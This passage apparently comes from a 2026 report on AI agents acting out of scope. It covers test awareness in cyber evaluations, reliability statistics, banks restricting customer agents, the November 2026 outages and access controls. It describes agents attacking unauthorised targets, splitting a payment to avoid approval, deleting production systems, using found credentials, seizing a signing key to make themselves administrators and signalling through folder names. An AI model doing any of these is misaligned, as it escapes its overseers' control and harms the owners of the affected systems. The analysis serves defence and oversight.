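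Both results may be correct, because the two organisations used different tests. Training can improve a model's behaviour in situations that resemble the training without changing it in others. In a 9 September note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its tests it had built after training, and cautioned that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. Each percentage describes a model in a particular set of situations, and here changing the situations reversed the ranking, so a customer choosing between the two models cannot treat either percentage as a fixed property of the model.

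### When an agent recognises the test

Astra often questioned whether its surroundings were real, sometimes with good reason. The model that simulated the command results made mistakes, and Astra correctly pointed out some of them. In some runs it gave the suspected simulation as a reason an attack was acceptable. If that belief drove its behaviour, the 29.2% figure overstates what Astra would do to a real project.

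But Astra's remarks are poor evidence of why it acted as it did. It once called a file's fingerprint fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, when it had 64. It could describe the same target as both real and simulated at different points in a single run, and it attacked some targets that it had earlier called probably real. Souly and colleagues suggest that the talk of simulation may have justified the behaviour rather than caused it, and Anthropic concluded the same about its own models after the summer's intrusions. They add that leaving the authorised scope breaks an instruction whether or not the target exists. That is a fair judgement of how well the model follows instructions, but it doesn't establish how often the model would harm real people.

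Recognising a test can also make a model behave better. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail much less often when it stated that the situation was a test than when it stated that the situation was real. Failure rates measured in tests may therefore be too low or too high, and researchers cannot correct them without knowing which.

Disguising a test environment better helps only up to a point. AISI gave the simulating model tools for details it had been getting wrong, such as file fingerprints, and let it repair mistakes that Astra noticed. A sandbox on real machines has a different weakness, because it contains traces of the people who run it. In April 2026, AISI reported that, despite its initial countermeasures, an OpenClaw agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred a human operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of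 the institute's research.

### A hardened network with no planted way in

Tests of ability are less vulnerable to this problem, because an agent that recognises a test might hold back but cannot succeed at a task it is unable to do.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI did not plant a route through it. An agent started on a machine with a network connection but no login, and was told only to gain administrator control of the research department's Windows systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

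AISI had told these agents to attack, so they were not rogue. The result still matters because an agent's abilities limit the damage it can do if it acts outside its assigned scope, and an employer can no longer assume that a well-configured internal network would stop it.

The defence had serious gaps, though. Nobody was watching the network, so no one could respond to an alarm. AISI had turned off an important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and a configuration error let the agents reach internal services that AISI had meant to shield. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, warned against concluding that a model could evade a capable security team.

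### Average success and consistency

The two Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but agents are rarely that consistent at ordinary work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same two sets of tasks five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent talks to customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers used the 26 τ-bench tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. They also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where possible.

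For each task they took the share of runs that succeeded, *p*, and calculated

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

then averaged the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way, including when every run fails, and 0 if half succeed and half fail. Two invented agents show how this differs from average success:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Results on ten tasks | Always succeeds on eight, always fails on two | Succeeds in four of five runs on every task |
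| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks likely to succeed five times in a row | 8 of 10 | About 3 of 10 |

Agents A and B look the same on a benchmark that reports only the average, but the difference matters to their employer. The employer can keep Agent A away from the two tasks it always fails, while Agent B might fail at any task. Agent B is still useful if a person checks every result, but without those checks, one successful trial is little reassurance that it will succeed later. Even an agent with a 95% chance of success at a daily job has only about a 36% chance of getting through 20 working days without a failure, assuming the days are independent.

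Consistency was low for all 15 models. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt the same task. Most models handled technical faults well, such as a tool that failed to respond, but many did worse when somebody reworded the instruction. A company that has tested a model with one phrasing may get different results when employees use another.

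An unreliable agent would be easier to leave unsupervised if its stated confidence showed when it was likely to be wrong. On average, recent models state confidence closer to their actual success rate than earlier models did. On the GAIA benchmark, however, their confidence is not noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and for some of the latest models it is worse. An approval rule that sends only low-confidence work to a person would therefore miss many errors.

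The newest models broke the airline's rules less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which matters to companies considering agents for accounting work. An AI model judged the violations, and its judgements may be unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues also tested only two sets of tasks and ran the models inside a single program for each, so another company's agent could behave quite differently.

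The study mainly measures honest mistakes, but Anthropic's replays of its own incidents showed that out-of-scope actions also vary from run to run. A single run without such actions therefore doesn't show that an agent will avoid them in other runs.

### The rule of three

Suppose the kitchen equipment wholesaler tries its agent on 300 invoices and the agent never goes out of scope. If the agent has an independent probability *p* of failing on each invoice, the chance of such a clean trial is (1 − *p*)^300. An agent with a 1% failure rate would therefore pass the trial about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

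If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the highest failure rate compatible with that result is about 3/*n*, using statisticians' usual 5% cut-off. This is called the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible rate | Failures this would mean in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 10 |

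The wholesaler's clean trial is consistent with an agent that never fails, but also with one that takes 1,000 out-of-scope actions if the company goes on to process 100,000 invoices. Any published failure rate of zero has similar uncertainty. For example, if GPT-5.5 had a clean record over 50 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 6%, close to the rate AISI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Repeated runs of the same scenario add less information than runs of new scenarios. If a researcher ran 60 scenarios five times each and every repeat of a scenario ended the same way, the 300 runs would provide only 60 independent results, and the limit would rise from 1% to 5%. AISI's design of 100 scenarios with five runs each has a milder form of this weakness, since Astra's runs of one scenario probably resembled each other more than its runs of different ones.

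The calculation also assumes that future work will resemble the trial. If the agent could pay all 300 invoices within the rules, the wholesaler has not yet seen what it does with an invoice it can't pay without breaking them.

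## Agents in banking, electricity and air traffic

If the wholesaler's agent pays an invoice twice, two companies have a bookkeeping problem. A similar mistake in a bank's payment system, a power station or an air traffic network can affect millions of people who never chose to use an agent. How likely that is depends first on what agents can access in each sector. Access creates exposure, meaning harm an agent could do. In the autumn of 2026, bankers, politicians and journalists often discussed exposure as though the harm had already happened.

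### Customers' agents inside bank accounts

In early September 2026, Meta introduced Muse, a personal agent that can browse the web, fill in forms and make purchases for its user, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Some bank customers gave agents their usernames and passwords. On 22 October, Axios reported that American banks were detecting agents inside customer accounts. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* says two people familiar with the situation then confirmed to Reuters that major banks were blocking the agents.

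Axios also reported that some agents had contacted bank call centres and that some appeared to act beyond their users' instructions. Only acting beyond instructions would make an agent rogue, and that claim has less support than the rest of the story. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* says the claim came from Axios, while Reuters confirmed the blocking. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks Axios named, said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. According to Gulf News, no confirmed report shows a customer losing money.

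The lack of confirmed losses is only mildly reassuring, because banks cannot always detect agents. When an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank's systems cannot tell it from the customer, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). If such an agent made an unwanted transfer, the bank might well classify the complaint as ordinary fraud or a customer's mistake.

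It is also unclear whether these agents are out of scope, because the customer has authorised the access and the bank has not. A banking industry source told Reuters that nobody can automatically call the activity unauthorised when the account holder shared the login voluntarily. The brokerage Charles Schwab offers one of the few published counts. It blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move clients' money, the National Law Review reports. Many of those agents may have been doing what the client asked, so this is not a count of rogue agents. Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls* quotes Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, as saying the blocks were few because people weren't using agents that way in their financial lives.

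### Reading an account and moving money

JPMorgan was the first large bank to announce its position, on 13 October, before the Axios report. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that letting in just any outside agent would be too risky for clients and the bank. The other banks followed with measures that differ from one another more than the headlines about "blocking" suggest.

| Institution | Agents that log in as the customer | What the institution still allows or plans |
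|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them | Read-only data through approved providers such as Plaid |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks them | — |
| Citigroup | Does not permit logins or transactions | Limited read-only data through approved providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks them | Planned read-only connection; its own assistant, Charley |
| Bank of America | Restricts their access | Is working out who would be liable for payments an agent authorises |
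| Wells Fargo | Allows them at the customer's risk, under terms effective 24 November | Agents may act, but the bank can limit or end their access |

The main distinction is between an agent that reads an account and one that moves money. An approved connection gives the agent a credential that works only for looking up balances and transactions, whereas a password gives it access to everything the customer can do. If a customer shares a password so that an agent can check a balance, the agent is also able to move money, even though it was only told to check the balance.

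Schwab plans to build its connection on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools. IBTimes UK notes that the standard does not make a connection read-only. Schwab has to do that through the permissions it sets.

An agent with a read-only credential for a bank account can still leak private information. A list of transactions shows where a person shops, travels and sees a doctor, and the agent can send it to the wrong person, as the agents in *Agents of Chaos* did with emails. But it cannot empty the account, even if it badly misunderstands its task.

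Two banks have assigned the loss to the customer when an agent's payment goes wrong. Under an agreement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, a Chase customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does. Wells Fargo's new terms treat all transactions that an agent starts as authorised, and the bank disclaims any duty to monitor them. The kitchen equipment wholesaler's agent split the $7,900 invoice into two payments to avoid approval. If the wholesaler's bank had such a clause, both payments would count as the company's own instructions, even though they broke the company's rule.

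These clauses settle who pays for a mistake but don't make one less likely. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, is working with AI providers on a more preventive measure, making sure a person authorises any money that leaves an account. The article also describes responsibility for an unintended payment as unresolved.

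Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. The first concern the National Law Review lists is the loss of cheap deposits. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move household money from checking accounts that pay about 0.1% interest into alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. A customer with a $10,000 balance would gain roughly $320 to $490 a year. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

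An agent that did this would be obeying instructions, so the companies warning about rogue agents would also lose money to well-behaved ones. The security argument still holds, because a shared password is a serious weakness whoever points it out, but the banks' restrictions are poor evidence of how often agents misbehave.

### Banks' own agents, and the regulator

Banks also run their own agents, but much less is public about them. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* summarises a Wall Street Journal report from June 2025 on "digital employees", some of which had company logins. One kind of agent at BNY found vulnerabilities in the bank's systems and wrote code to patch them, but had to ask a human manager for approval. Another validated payment instructions. Neither had broad access to company information. JPMorgan was still deciding, case by case, how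 much access to give its agents.

That report is well over a year old, and banks may have extended their agents' powers since. Unlike customers' agents, BNY's agents use credentials the bank issued to them, so it can tell which actions are theirs and can withdraw their access without locking out a customer.

Jonathan Gould, the US Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, told Scripps News that banks had spent months strengthening their defences and were using AI against AI agents. He discussed agents as outside intruders, and did not address how much a bank should let its own agents do or who should compensate a customer whose agent makes a mistake.

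### Electricity

An electricity company has two kinds of computer network. The office network carries email, bills and maintenance records. The operational technology network opens and closes breakers, sets generator output and monitors the power lines.

Office staff can often undo a mistake, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup, but a wrong command to a breaker can cut off customers immediately, and a damaged transformer has to be repaired or replaced. Control equipment also stays in service for decades, and operators can't restart it whenever a patch comes out. Some older equipment executes any correctly formatted command without checking who sent it.

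Utilities therefore put barriers between the two networks, but engineers and suppliers usually need some way to connect across them. An agent on the office network can threaten the grid if it finds one of those connections and a credential that works on the other side. OpenAI's agents moved through Hugging Face in much the same way, with each set of credentials giving them access to the next system.

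Most uses of AI in electricity are advisory. Utilities use it to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, to look for damage in photographs of power lines, and to predict which equipment will fail. A person or an older control program then acts on the result. A bad forecast can still do harm if it leads operators to schedule too few power stations, but somebody has a chance to question it first.

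Some grid equipment acts without human input. A protective relay disconnects a faulty line in a fraction of a second, far faster than an operator could. But engineers set its rules in advance and can test them. A language model that chose its own sequence of switching operations would be much harder to test because, like any agent, it would be less predictable than a workflow.

Official guidance advises against giving language models that role. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators to consider first whether AI suits the job, to keep a person responsible for decisions, and to plan for the AI's failure. They prefer designs that send data out of the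 control network over designs that give an AI system access to that network. They also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. The guidance does not bind utilities.

AISI has tested whether agents could attack this sort of equipment when instructed to. An attack on its simulated industrial plant, Cooling Tower, requires a chain of seven steps. In March 2026, AISI reported that the most recent models completed fewer than two of the seven on average. In May, it reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. No defenders were watching the simulated plant, and the agents were following orders, so the test measured only ability. Still, the result suggests that utilities should no longer rely on agents being unfamiliar with industrial equipment to stop one that reaches it.

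There is no publicly documented case of an AI agent acting out of scope in a power grid. Utilities have security reasons to keep details of control-room faults private, so a minor case would probably not become public.

### The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

Air traffic entered the debate about rogue agents after an outage on Friday 13 November, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. It was the longest such stop since 11 September 2001. Microsoft's systems had failed the day before, and those of several other large organisations failed over the next four days. The table draws mainly on the Associated Press account in the Los Angeles Times, *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

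| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and other services, for nearly 24 hours | A hidden software defect, extra traffic and missing capacity |
| 13 November | FAA | Radio and radar feeds at 17 of 22 regional control centres | A contractor's router installation |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Online banking and payments, for hours | A software bug in its own hardware systems |
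| 16 November | United Airlines | Systems needed for departures | A technology-related issue |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and other services | A faulty internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | Scheduled routine maintenance |

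Nobody has produced evidence that an agent caused any of the seven incidents. The support for other explanations ranges from strong to weak. In one case, sworn rivals agree that a router was the cause, while in another the only explanation is a single phrase from a press office.

### The ground stop

Days before the ground stop, the FAA had unveiled digital control towers in Florida and Alaska and added AI tools to its systems (Sunnucks, 2026, *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware*). Air Space Intelligence, one of the FAA's suppliers, said on the day of the stop that its technology had not caused it. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) also says there was no link to the FAA's routing tool, the Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. No public account describes an agent with the power to instruct aircraft or to change the telecommunications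 network where the failure began.

FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary findings that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave a House subcommittee on 1 December. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, tried to install a new router at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and gave up. He returned on 13 November, unaware that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault. The fault kept the router from configuring itself properly, but he forced the installation through, which set off a cascade on a backup copper line and flooded the network with signals.

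Older equipment became unstable as 1,000 connection attempts arrived every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights on the day of the ground stop, though not all because of it.

The companies disagree about whose fault this was. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) reports that L3Harris has not explained why 68 other devices of the same model were running without trouble. Cisco, which made the routers that the flood overwhelmed, wrote in a postmortem that L3Harris had switched on a broadcasting feature in the wrong part of the network and had been slow to notice the instability. The new router's maker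 says the device performed as L3Harris had configured it. These positions come from a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.

This dispute is useful evidence because each company has a reason to blame somebody else. L3Harris faces a possible investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general, so it would have a strong incentive to mention it if another party's AI had touched the routers. The dispute is weaker evidence about L3Harris's own tools, because the company would have no such incentive to reveal that it had used AI to prepare the configuration. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy says L3Harris has refused to hand over its logs from that day, and L3Harris says it has given full access.

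The FAA has had this kind of failure before, without AI agents. In November 2009, a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor caused hundreds of flight delays and cancellations.

### Microsoft's cascade, and the thinner explanations

In Microsoft's published account, executive Charles Lamanna described three factors behind the outage, which Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* sets out. In July, Microsoft began installing a fix with a hidden defect on its gateway servers, which pass traffic to services such as Outlook. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams traffic moved onto the same gateway. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service because of an unrelated problem.

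According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, the defect was a form of lock contention, in which many tasks queue for the same resource and delay each other. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they concentrated on weaker machines, and the problem was worse on newer ones with more processor cores.

Automatic traffic management then spread the failure. When a server stopped responding, the system sent its users to the remaining servers, making them more likely to fail too. If traffic is evenly spread, losing 14% of capacity means each remaining server carries about 16% more than usual, while losing 80% means each would have to carry five times its usual load. More than 80% of the servers were unresponsive in under two hours. The system was following a fixed rule, which worked as its designers intended but in conditions they had not planned for.

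Microsoft had already denied on 13 November that the outage was "related to cyber or AI / agents", in a statement quoted by Fox 2 Detroit's *Is it AI?*. It initially attributed the failure to a network capacity upgrade and gave the fuller account three days later. Bri Frost of the security firm Cloud Range told Sunnucks that companies tend to make such denials before they finish investigating. The fuller account is consistent with the denial, because no step in it requires an agent. But Microsoft has not explained what the July fix was for, and its denial doesn't clearly address whether a programmer used AI to write the fix.

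JPMorgan has given much less detail. Its spokesperson blamed a bug and ruled out a cyberattack. An FBI official traced the problem to a software release that Chase had installed earlier the same day (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*). Customers of other banks reported delays in transactions involving Chase, which probably explains why several banks seemed to fail together. United, Apple and Marriott gave explanations too brief to check.

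### Mullin's theory and Marcus's doubts

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin offered another explanation on Fox News on the evening of 16 November. "I believe that it's the SI," he said, using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". A few hours earlier, a contact in the technology industry had suggested to him that programs that write and repair their own code could set off further changes until they overwhelmed systems too slow to keep up.

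Mullin did not name the contact or any program, and he presented no technical evidence. IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) also reports that CISA, part of his department, had told him the incidents were unrelated. His often-quoted 98% certainty was that no cyberattack had occurred, and he did not explain how he arrived at that figure.

Mullin narrowed his theory the next day to the banks and United. He told CNBC that the FAA's failure was a completely separate issue, caused by old copper wiring, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Cornered on Spate of Major Outages*. A program that rewrites live software without supervision could cause an outage, and the agent that deleted an AWS environment in December 2025 did something similar. But there is no sign that such a program was running at Chase or United. Even so, one headline on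 Lichtenberg's article said the White House was starting to admit that readers' bank accounts were "under attack from rogue AI".

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry, took Mullin's remarks as an overdue admission. He told Lichtenberg that he shared the intuition of Mullin's contact and doubted that the companies were being fully candid or had completed a full investigation. His doubt was reasonable on 17 November, and Bedford's testimony and Cisco's postmortem have since answered much of it for the FAA. Nothing comparable has appeared for Chase, so the doubt remains there. But a lack of candour is no more evidence of an AI failure than of an embarrassing human mistake.

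### Perlroth's explanation

In an X post reproduced in NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*, cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth suggested that AI played an indirect role in the outages. She argued that AI now finds software flaws faster than companies can fix them, so companies rush out updates that break things. She added that what she was hearing did not contradict the message that "most of this is the result of screwy updates".

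The first part of her argument has good support. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, checked it against public data. Vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. October alone had 17,049, nearly four times as many as October 2025. The records do not show whether AI found a given flaw, but Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck said that the use of AI to hunt for flaws was driving most of the increase.

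The danger has not grown at the same pace. Bressers counted 1,363 of this year's 100,000 flaws as known to have been exploited, about 1.4%, and the group of flaws that most urgently need patching has grown little. Perlroth also wrote that the mean time to exploit a flaw had fallen to minus seven days, meaning that attackers typically exploit a flaw before a fix exists. VulnCheck found a median of 80 days after publication in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Both could be true, but the median better describes a typical exploited flaw, because a few flaws that attackers used long before publication can pull the mean below zero without moving the median much.

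Companies are patching much more. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to *Patching in the AI age* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told Reuters that emergency patches now reach core systems within hours, often without full testing. His company sells security testing, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said that patching can cause short-term disruption.

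Perlroth's explanation fits the NSA's outage best, and that is the only one of the seven for which it has direct official support. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after being patched for flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and that this had happened at the NSA. AI had helped find those flaws. The explanation fits the FAA's outage badly, because the technician was replacing a copper line, not installing a security patch. Microsoft's July fix had been running for more than three months before it caused trouble, so it was not an emergency patch that failed on installation, although Microsoft may have tested it too narrowly. Apple blamed an internal update, and the FBI official traced Chase's failure to a software release, but neither company has given the reason for its change.

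### Whether seven in six days needs a common cause

Some observers thought the timing alone pointed to a connection. In Fox 5 Atlanta's *FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial*, Rajiv Garg, a business professor at Emory University, said he saw no public sign of a link, but it seemed impossible to him that so many organisations would have the same trouble with a patch in one week.

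That depends on how often such outages normally occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outages of this size happen independently and average one a week. Seven or more would then occur in the same week about once in 12,000 weeks. If the average were two a week, it would happen about once in 220 weeks, or roughly every four years.

The count of seven is also somewhat inflated, because journalists were looking for more failures after those at Microsoft and the FAA. In a quieter week, few people outside Marriott would have heard about its sign-in problem. More frequent updates could also raise the average number of outages for everyone, even if no two outages were directly linked. Micah Manzano, who runs an AI software company, suggested to Sunnucks that airlines, banks and agencies share the same few suppliers, so one bad update can look like several separate failures. None of the published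 explanations identifies such a supplier.

### What would show that an agent caused an outage

Much of the argument in November mixed up different ways AI can contribute to an outage, only some of which involve an agent acting on a live system.

| AI's part in the outage | Case | Rogue agent? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent changes or deletes part of a production system | Kiro at AWS, December 2025 | Yes, if the change was out of scope |
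| AI writes code that people approve and install | None confirmed in November 2026 | No |
| AI finds a flaw, and the patch for it breaks something | The NSA network, by Clayton's account | No |
| Demand from AI services overloads older systems | None confirmed in November 2026 | No, unless the agents behind it were out of scope |

To attribute an outage to an agent, investigators would first need to identify an agent that had access to the failed system at the time. They would then need a log that ties the damaging command to the agent's credential, with a timestamp from before the failure. If the agent used an employee's credential, as Kiro did, the system's log might show only the employee's name, so they would also need the agent's own record of its commands. Large companies change their systems constantly, so a command issued just before a failure may not have caused it. A stronger test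 is to repeat the command on a copy of the system and see whether the copy fails in the same way.

That would establish the cause but not whether the agent was rogue. Investigators would also need to check the agent's instructions and permissions to see whether anyone had authorised the change. An agent that causes an outage by installing a faulty update on an engineer's order has acted within its scope and is not rogue.

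Marcus suggested that outsiders might do this work from public logs, as researchers have with some of OpenAI's incidents. The routers in Arkansas and the servers at Chase have no public history, unlike the German wiki, so outsiders depend on what the owners release. The decisive records are the commands entered at El Dorado on 13 November and the origin of the router's configuration for the FAA, and the contents of the 16 November software release and the names of the people or programs that wrote and approved it for Chase. Eugene-Patrice Nkomba, a technology consultant with experience in federal cybersecurity, told Sunnucks that companies rarely disclose whether AI wrote or changed the code involved in a failure.

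## Limiting what an agent can reach

Agents have deleted live systems at Replit, AWS and PocketOS, though nobody has shown that an agent caused any of the November outages. Each agent had credentials that allowed the deletion, and at Replit the only barrier was an instruction. An access control does not depend on the agent's compliance, because the system that receives a command checks the agent's credential and refuses any command the credential does not cover. This holds whether the agent sent the command by mistake, on an attacker's instructions or to take a forbidden shortcut.

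*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) gives detailed official advice on such controls. The Directorate wrote it with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. One of the five, CISA (2026), announced the guidance on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the kitchen equipment wholesaler probably shouldn't let an agent pay invoices at all.

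The agencies illustrate their advice with invented scenarios and report no trials of it. Most evidence about individual controls comes from incidents, which reveal more about how a control failed than about how much harm it prevented.

### An identity for each agent

An agent with a separate identity has its own account and key, which it doesn't share with employees or other agents. The systems it connects to can then log which agent acted, give it fewer permissions than the person it works for, and shut it off without locking anyone else out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise keeping a register of agents and their roles, and refusing any agent or key not listed.

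This addresses the failure at AWS, where the Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and so could bypass the two-person rule. It would also help the banks that cannot tell an agent from a customer, and it would have helped OpenAI, whose agents shared one credential for the package server.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how to do this in practice. In a February concept paper, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), its cybersecurity centre asked basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 responses. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, then set out ten principles with three co-authors on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's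 *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should be traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. It plans to publish a practical guide, but the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. (US federal agencies now have to write "SI" instead of "AI".)

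The main drawback of giving each agent its own identity is the administrative work. An agent that starts ten helpers for five minutes needs ten more identities, and somebody has to be responsible for each. An identity also doesn't limit what an agent can reach on its own, since a company can give a properly registered agent far too much access. An agent that finds another user's credential can also act under that user's name, as OpenAI's agents did on Hugging Face's site, and the log then records the wrong party.

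### Credentials that expire

A short-lived credential covers one task and stops working soon afterwards. For the wholesaler's $4,180 invoice, an issuing service could give the agent a credential that allows one payment of that amount to that supplier within the next ten minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want systems to recheck permission at every request. A system that checks only when the agent starts may keep accepting a permission that somebody has since withdrawn.

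Forgotten credentials become harmless once they expire. The 14 Hugging Face user credentials that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset were useful to them only because they still worked. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), an August post on NIST's cybersecurity blog, lists long-lived keys among the old bad habits that companies are repeating with agents. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese summary of the post, describes one remedy, which is to tie a credential to a second secret so that somebody who copies only the credential can't use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised broader guidelines on protecting such credentials.

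Short-lived credentials may cut off an agent halfway through a long job, and if the service that issues them fails, every agent that depends on it stops. They also do little to prevent fast damage. The PocketOS agent deleted the database and its backups in about nine seconds, so a ten-minute credential that allowed deletion would have given it enough time.

The service that issues credentials can also fail. OpenAI reports that on 9 July its rebuilt package server issued year-long credentials to agents without verifying their identity. The agents then tried and failed to gain administrator access, but on 13 July they used another flaw to take the key that the server used to sign credentials. On 19 July, agents used this key to make themselves administrators again. Expiry dates don't limit an agent's access if it can issue itself new credentials.

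### Reading without writing

An agent with read-only access can look up a record, but the system blocks any attempt to change it. This access lets the wholesaler's agent check an invoice against the supplier file without giving it the power to redirect later payments.

An agent also shouldn't be able to rewrite the record of its own actions. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives an agent broad write access to install security patches. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The agencies recommend keeping agents away from logs and holding any log deletion request until a person reviews it.

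Sometimes only someone other than the agent's user can enforce a limit. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that Australia's cyber agency reissued its warning in August after the fitness-class case. The agent had also booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The user could have told the agent not to, but only the gym could make its own server reject the bookings.

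A read-only agent is much less useful, because a person has to carry out whatever it recommends. It can still leak what it reads, and a service meant for reading may also let it make changes. In May, OpenAI gave some training workloads a controlled service for fetching web content. It found that agents had used the service to send write requests to Hugging Face, with credentials they had found online, and had created a repository there. In July, agents also unexpectedly used folder names as messages.

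During the July intrusion, narrow permissions also limited what one agent could reach. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, executed code on a Hugging Face server and obtained a temporary credential for that machine. It could read information about the machine and the program it was in, but Hugging Face's systems denied its attempts to list other resources or read stored secrets. This did not prevent the wider break-in, because other agents gained administrator-level access by different routes.

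### Separate test and production systems

Programmers usually try a change on a copy of a system, so that a mistake damages only the copy. If the agent at Replit had had access only to a copy, the same destructive commands would not have touched the company's data.

At PocketOS, the separation between test and live systems failed because the agent, working in a staging environment, could use a credential that also worked in production. To prevent this, a company has to make sure that no credential available in a test environment works on live systems, including credentials for outside suppliers such as hosting services. An address used in a test can also lead to a real system, as when Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.

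A copy of the production system costs money and takes work to keep up to date. If it contains real customer records, it exposes them in a place the company may protect less carefully. If it contains invented records, it may miss faults that appear only with real data or heavy traffic. Somebody also has to move the finished change into production, and if the agent does that, the copy no longer protects the production system.

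This control suits a coding agent better than the wholesaler's agent, which has to use the live bank account to do its job. For agents like that, a test system is useful only for trials. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing an agent in a sandbox first, then expanding its access in stages and reducing it after failures.

### Restricted outbound connections

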